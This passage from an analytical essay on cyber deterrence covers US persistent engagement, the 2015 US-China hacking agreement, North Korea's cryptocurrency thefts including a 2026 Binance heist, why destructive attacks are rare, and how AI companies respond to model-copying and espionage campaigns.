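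Fischerkeller and Harknett want the United States to engage its opponents continuously, below the level of armed conflict. In *Cyber Persistence and National Security*, Fischerkeller (2023) contrasts this with nuclear strategy, in which a state's security depends on its opponent deciding not to attack. He argues that states gain security in cyberspace by persistently taking the initiative, because many small operations can add up to a strategic advantage without any one of them justifying war.

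Constant engagement mainly raises the attacker's costs in the formula and lowers its chance of success. If US teams find an enemy's tools early and publish them, or break into its servers and disrupt an operation, the enemy has to rebuild. Because this doesn't depend on the enemy fearing a penalty, it can work on states that have little to lose from sanctions.

*Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition and Deterrence in Cyberspace* (Miller and Pollard, 2019) describes persistent engagement as a central element of the strategy of US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force. In *Deterrence in cyberspace*, published in The Strategist, Nye accepted it as an addition to deterrence rather than a replacement, and wrote that it could reinforce deterrence by making attacks more burdensome for an adversary. Critics fear that it will provoke new kinds of retaliation and help offensive tools spread.

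The public record cannot settle this argument. North Korean theft reached new highs after Cyber Command adopted its strategy of constant engagement, so the strategy has not stopped one of the best-known attackers. But most operations under the strategy are secret, and nobody knows how much North Korea would have stolen without them.

### The 2015 agreement between the United States and China

The most promising example of deterring theft by a major state began with the 2014 charges against the five Chinese officers. In summer 2015, the US government signalled that it might impose sanctions over commercial hacking. On September 25, 2015, Obama and President Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support hacking to steal intellectual property for economic advantage. China had previously rejected the American distinction between commercial and other spying. Nye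 credited China's change of position to embarrassment and the threat of sanctions, but was less sure that its behaviour had changed too.

In June 2016, the security company FireEye reported that the China-based groups it followed had broken into about 60 networks in February 2013 but fewer than 10 in May 2016. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement.

Several explanations fit this timing. The charges against the officers came in May 2014, so American pressure may have worked before Xi signed anything. Security companies had also been publishing details of Chinese operations, which made the groups' tools easier to detect. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on corruption, and may have wanted to stop officers from hacking companies for private gain. FireEye could count only the intrusions it discovered, so if China gave the work to fewer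 and more careful teams, the number of detected intrusions would fall faster than the amount of theft.

These explanations can all be partly true. The agreement probably reinforced a change that China had its own reasons to make. The agreement held only in part. In November 2018, Joyce, by then a senior adviser at the NSA, said that China had gone well beyond its limits, though he also said the number of attacks had fallen dramatically since 2015.

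The case suggests that punishment and entanglement can influence a state when the demand is narrow and the state wants something from the relationship. Xi could give up commercial hacking while keeping ordinary espionage, and China had a lot of trade to protect. Nye lists further measures the United States could have used if the agreement failed, including lawsuits against foreign companies that profited from stolen secrets and bans on importing their goods. Some American companies opposed harsh measures because they feared reprisals and thought it cheaper to accept the thefts.

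### North Korea and the Binance theft

North Korea has much less to protect. The United States sanctioned Lazarus, a North Korean state hacking group, in 2019, according to Financial Express' *What is TraderTraitor?* (2026). US prosecutors charged one North Korean programmer in 2018 and two more in 2021, accusing the three of schemes to steal more than $1.3 billion. Prosecutors said all three worked for North Korea's military intelligence agency, which would not hand them over for trial in the United States.

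Publicly blaming North Korean hackers did not stop their thefts from growing. In December 2024, the FBI blamed TraderTraitor, its name for a North Korean operation that steals cryptocurrency, for a $308 million theft from a Japanese exchange (SecurityWeek, *FBI Blames North Korea for $308M Cryptocurrency Hack*, 2024). Two months later, it blamed the same operation for stealing $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit. Groups linked to North Korea stole $2.02 billion in 2025, 51% more than in the previous year, according to figures from the security company CrowdStrike in Fortune (2026).

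On October 29, 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. This was nearly as much as the $6.75 billion in cryptocurrency that the security company CertiK had estimated North Korean hackers stole over the previous decade (Modern Consensus, *North Korean Hackers 'Industrialized' Crypto Theft*).

#### Fast attribution and weak punishment

Attribution was fast this time. Two companies that trace cryptocurrency blamed TraderTraitor within a day, and the FBI confirmed it on October 31, according to Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026). Most cryptocurrency transfers appear on a public ledger, so investigators can follow stolen coins in a way they cannot follow copied files. The speed supports Lindsay's argument that large attacks are easier to attribute, but the theft itself counts against his argument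 that deterrence works when the stakes are high. If the FBI is right, North Korea took a sum that guaranteed a major investigation and evidently did not fear the result.

One reason may be that quick attribution did not lead to a united response. On the day of the FBI's announcement, President Trump told reporters, "We don't know if it's North Korea," as Yeni Şafak's *FBI* (2026) reported. A week later, the State Department urged other governments to enforce existing sanctions, while South Korea was still considering its own, according to The Korea Times' *US calls for coordinated action against N. Korean cyber threats* (2026). North Korea has long denied carrying out such thefts. The FBI did not name any individuals, and IBTimes UK's *Who Is TraderTraitor?* (2026) notes that the shared label does not prove that the same people robbed both Bybit and Binance.

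The United States had also announced new sanctions on North Korean networks the day before the Binance theft. They covered ten people and one organisation involved in getting North Koreans hired abroad as computer workers under false identities, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *US Sanctions Facilitators Of North Korean IT Worker Schemes Targeting Businesses* (2026). One of the Russians on the list allegedly helped convert about $3.5 million in cryptocurrency. Sanctions on such helpers can make it harder for North Korea to spend what it steals, but these sanctions targeted a different scheme and came too late to affect the planning of the theft.

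#### Freezing the money

The authorities did better at recovering the proceeds. Some of the stolen coins were stablecoins, which the company that issues them can freeze. Issuers and other partners helped to freeze close to $3 billion within the first day. By late November, the United States had helped to freeze, seize or return over $2.9 billion and had gone to court to claim $1.1 billion of it, according to Texas Border Business' *U.S. Seeks to Recover Over $1B Stolen by North Korea*. Much less had reached Binance, which received a first payment of about $27.8 million in early December, according to Jeong's *Binance claws back first slice of $6.3 billion it lost*.

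Freezing money after a theft is deterrence by denial, because it reduces what the theft is worth. It did not depend on attribution in this case, since it began before the FBI had named anyone. But even if the thieves never recover the frozen money, they may keep up to about $3.4 billion, minus the cost of laundering it. That is more than North Korea's total for 2025, and 340 times the $10 million limit on an OC4 budget. To reduce the proceeds to $10 million, the authorities would have had to freeze more than 99.8% of the money.

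Sanctions and charges may have made it harder for North Korea to hire helpers and spend the money. But for a country that is already isolated and short of foreign currency, the additional penalty has been far too small to outweigh gains on this scale.

### Why major powers rarely use destructive attacks

Theft is common, but destructive attacks between major powers are rare. Nye lists several damaging attacks, including the Stuxnet attack on Iran, the destruction of data on some 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco, and the 2015 attack that cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. Most victims were companies or less powerful states, and Nye considers the effects on national security modest. No major power has caused the catastrophe that American officials have warned about since the 1990s.

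Fear of punishment may partly explain attackers' restraint. The United States says it may respond to a cyberattack by any necessary and proportionate means, including military force, so an attacker cannot assume the conflict will stay in cyberspace. A state that caused a long blackout in a nuclear-armed country would take an enormous risk, even if its chance of being identified were only moderate. Economic ties give China another reason for restraint.

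States may also hold back because these attacks are hard to control. An attacker can rarely test its weapon on an exact copy of the target, and the defender may repair the flaw it exploits before the attacker uses it. Former officials described American plans to use computer code against air defences in Iraq in 2003 and Libya in 2011. Uncertainty about the effects and concern for the laws of war may have stopped those plans. In 2017 the malware NotPetya, which the United States and Britain blamed on Russia's military, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The White House put the damage at $10 billion. Russia may have meant to harm only Ukraine and lost control of the attack.

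Deterrence is hard to separate from these practical obstacles, because either could explain the absence of attacks. States also continue to prepare. In April 2026, the FBI and other US agencies warned that hackers affiliated with Iran were exploiting industrial controllers across US infrastructure. AI could help attackers map complicated systems and predict what their weapons will do. If uncertainty has held them back, destructive attacks may become more common as it shrinks, but better tools should matter less if they have mainly feared retaliation.

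### Attackers of AI systems

A company that sells access to a model can punish an attacker by closing its accounts. In the large copying campaigns, this has cost attackers little more than the price of new accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the Chinese companies it accuses of copying it had no legitimate access to lose.

Public accusations have not visibly stopped DeepSeek and Moonshot either. Anthropic named both companies in February 2026 and has attributed far more copying to them since then than before, though its detection may also have improved. If its figures are right, the companies either did not expect to be named again or did not mind being named.

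The US government has since threatened sanctions and issued its joint warning about the copying campaigns. Anthropic's published counts end in July, so they cannot be used to judge whether the September warning had any effect. These companies may have more to fear from sanctions than North Korea does, because they want foreign customers, investors and chips. But China's government has defended them, whereas in 2015 Xi agreed to condemn the behaviour the United States complained about. The 2015 agreement also covers only what governments do or knowingly support, so it may not apply to a company that collects a chatbot's answers through false accounts.

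Anthropic banned the accounts of the hackers behind the 2025 espionage campaign and publicly blamed a Chinese state group. Outsiders cannot tell whether the hackers then stopped or moved to other models. If Anthropic is right about the Russian-linked group it described a year later, these measures did not deter other states.

Better safeguards sometimes change what an attacker does. Zhipu switched from copying Fable 5 to copying less protected models, so the safeguards made its copying less valuable but did not end it.

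Punishment is more promising against the people a state recruits than against the state itself. US authorities arrested both the Google engineer accused of copying AI secrets for Chinese companies and the OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a microphone. An employee who lives near the office cannot rely on a foreign government for protection, and prison is a far harsher penalty for one person than sanctions are for a large state. If the threat of prison makes employees harder to recruit, it makes the state's task harder too, but it offers no protection against hackers who stay in their home country.
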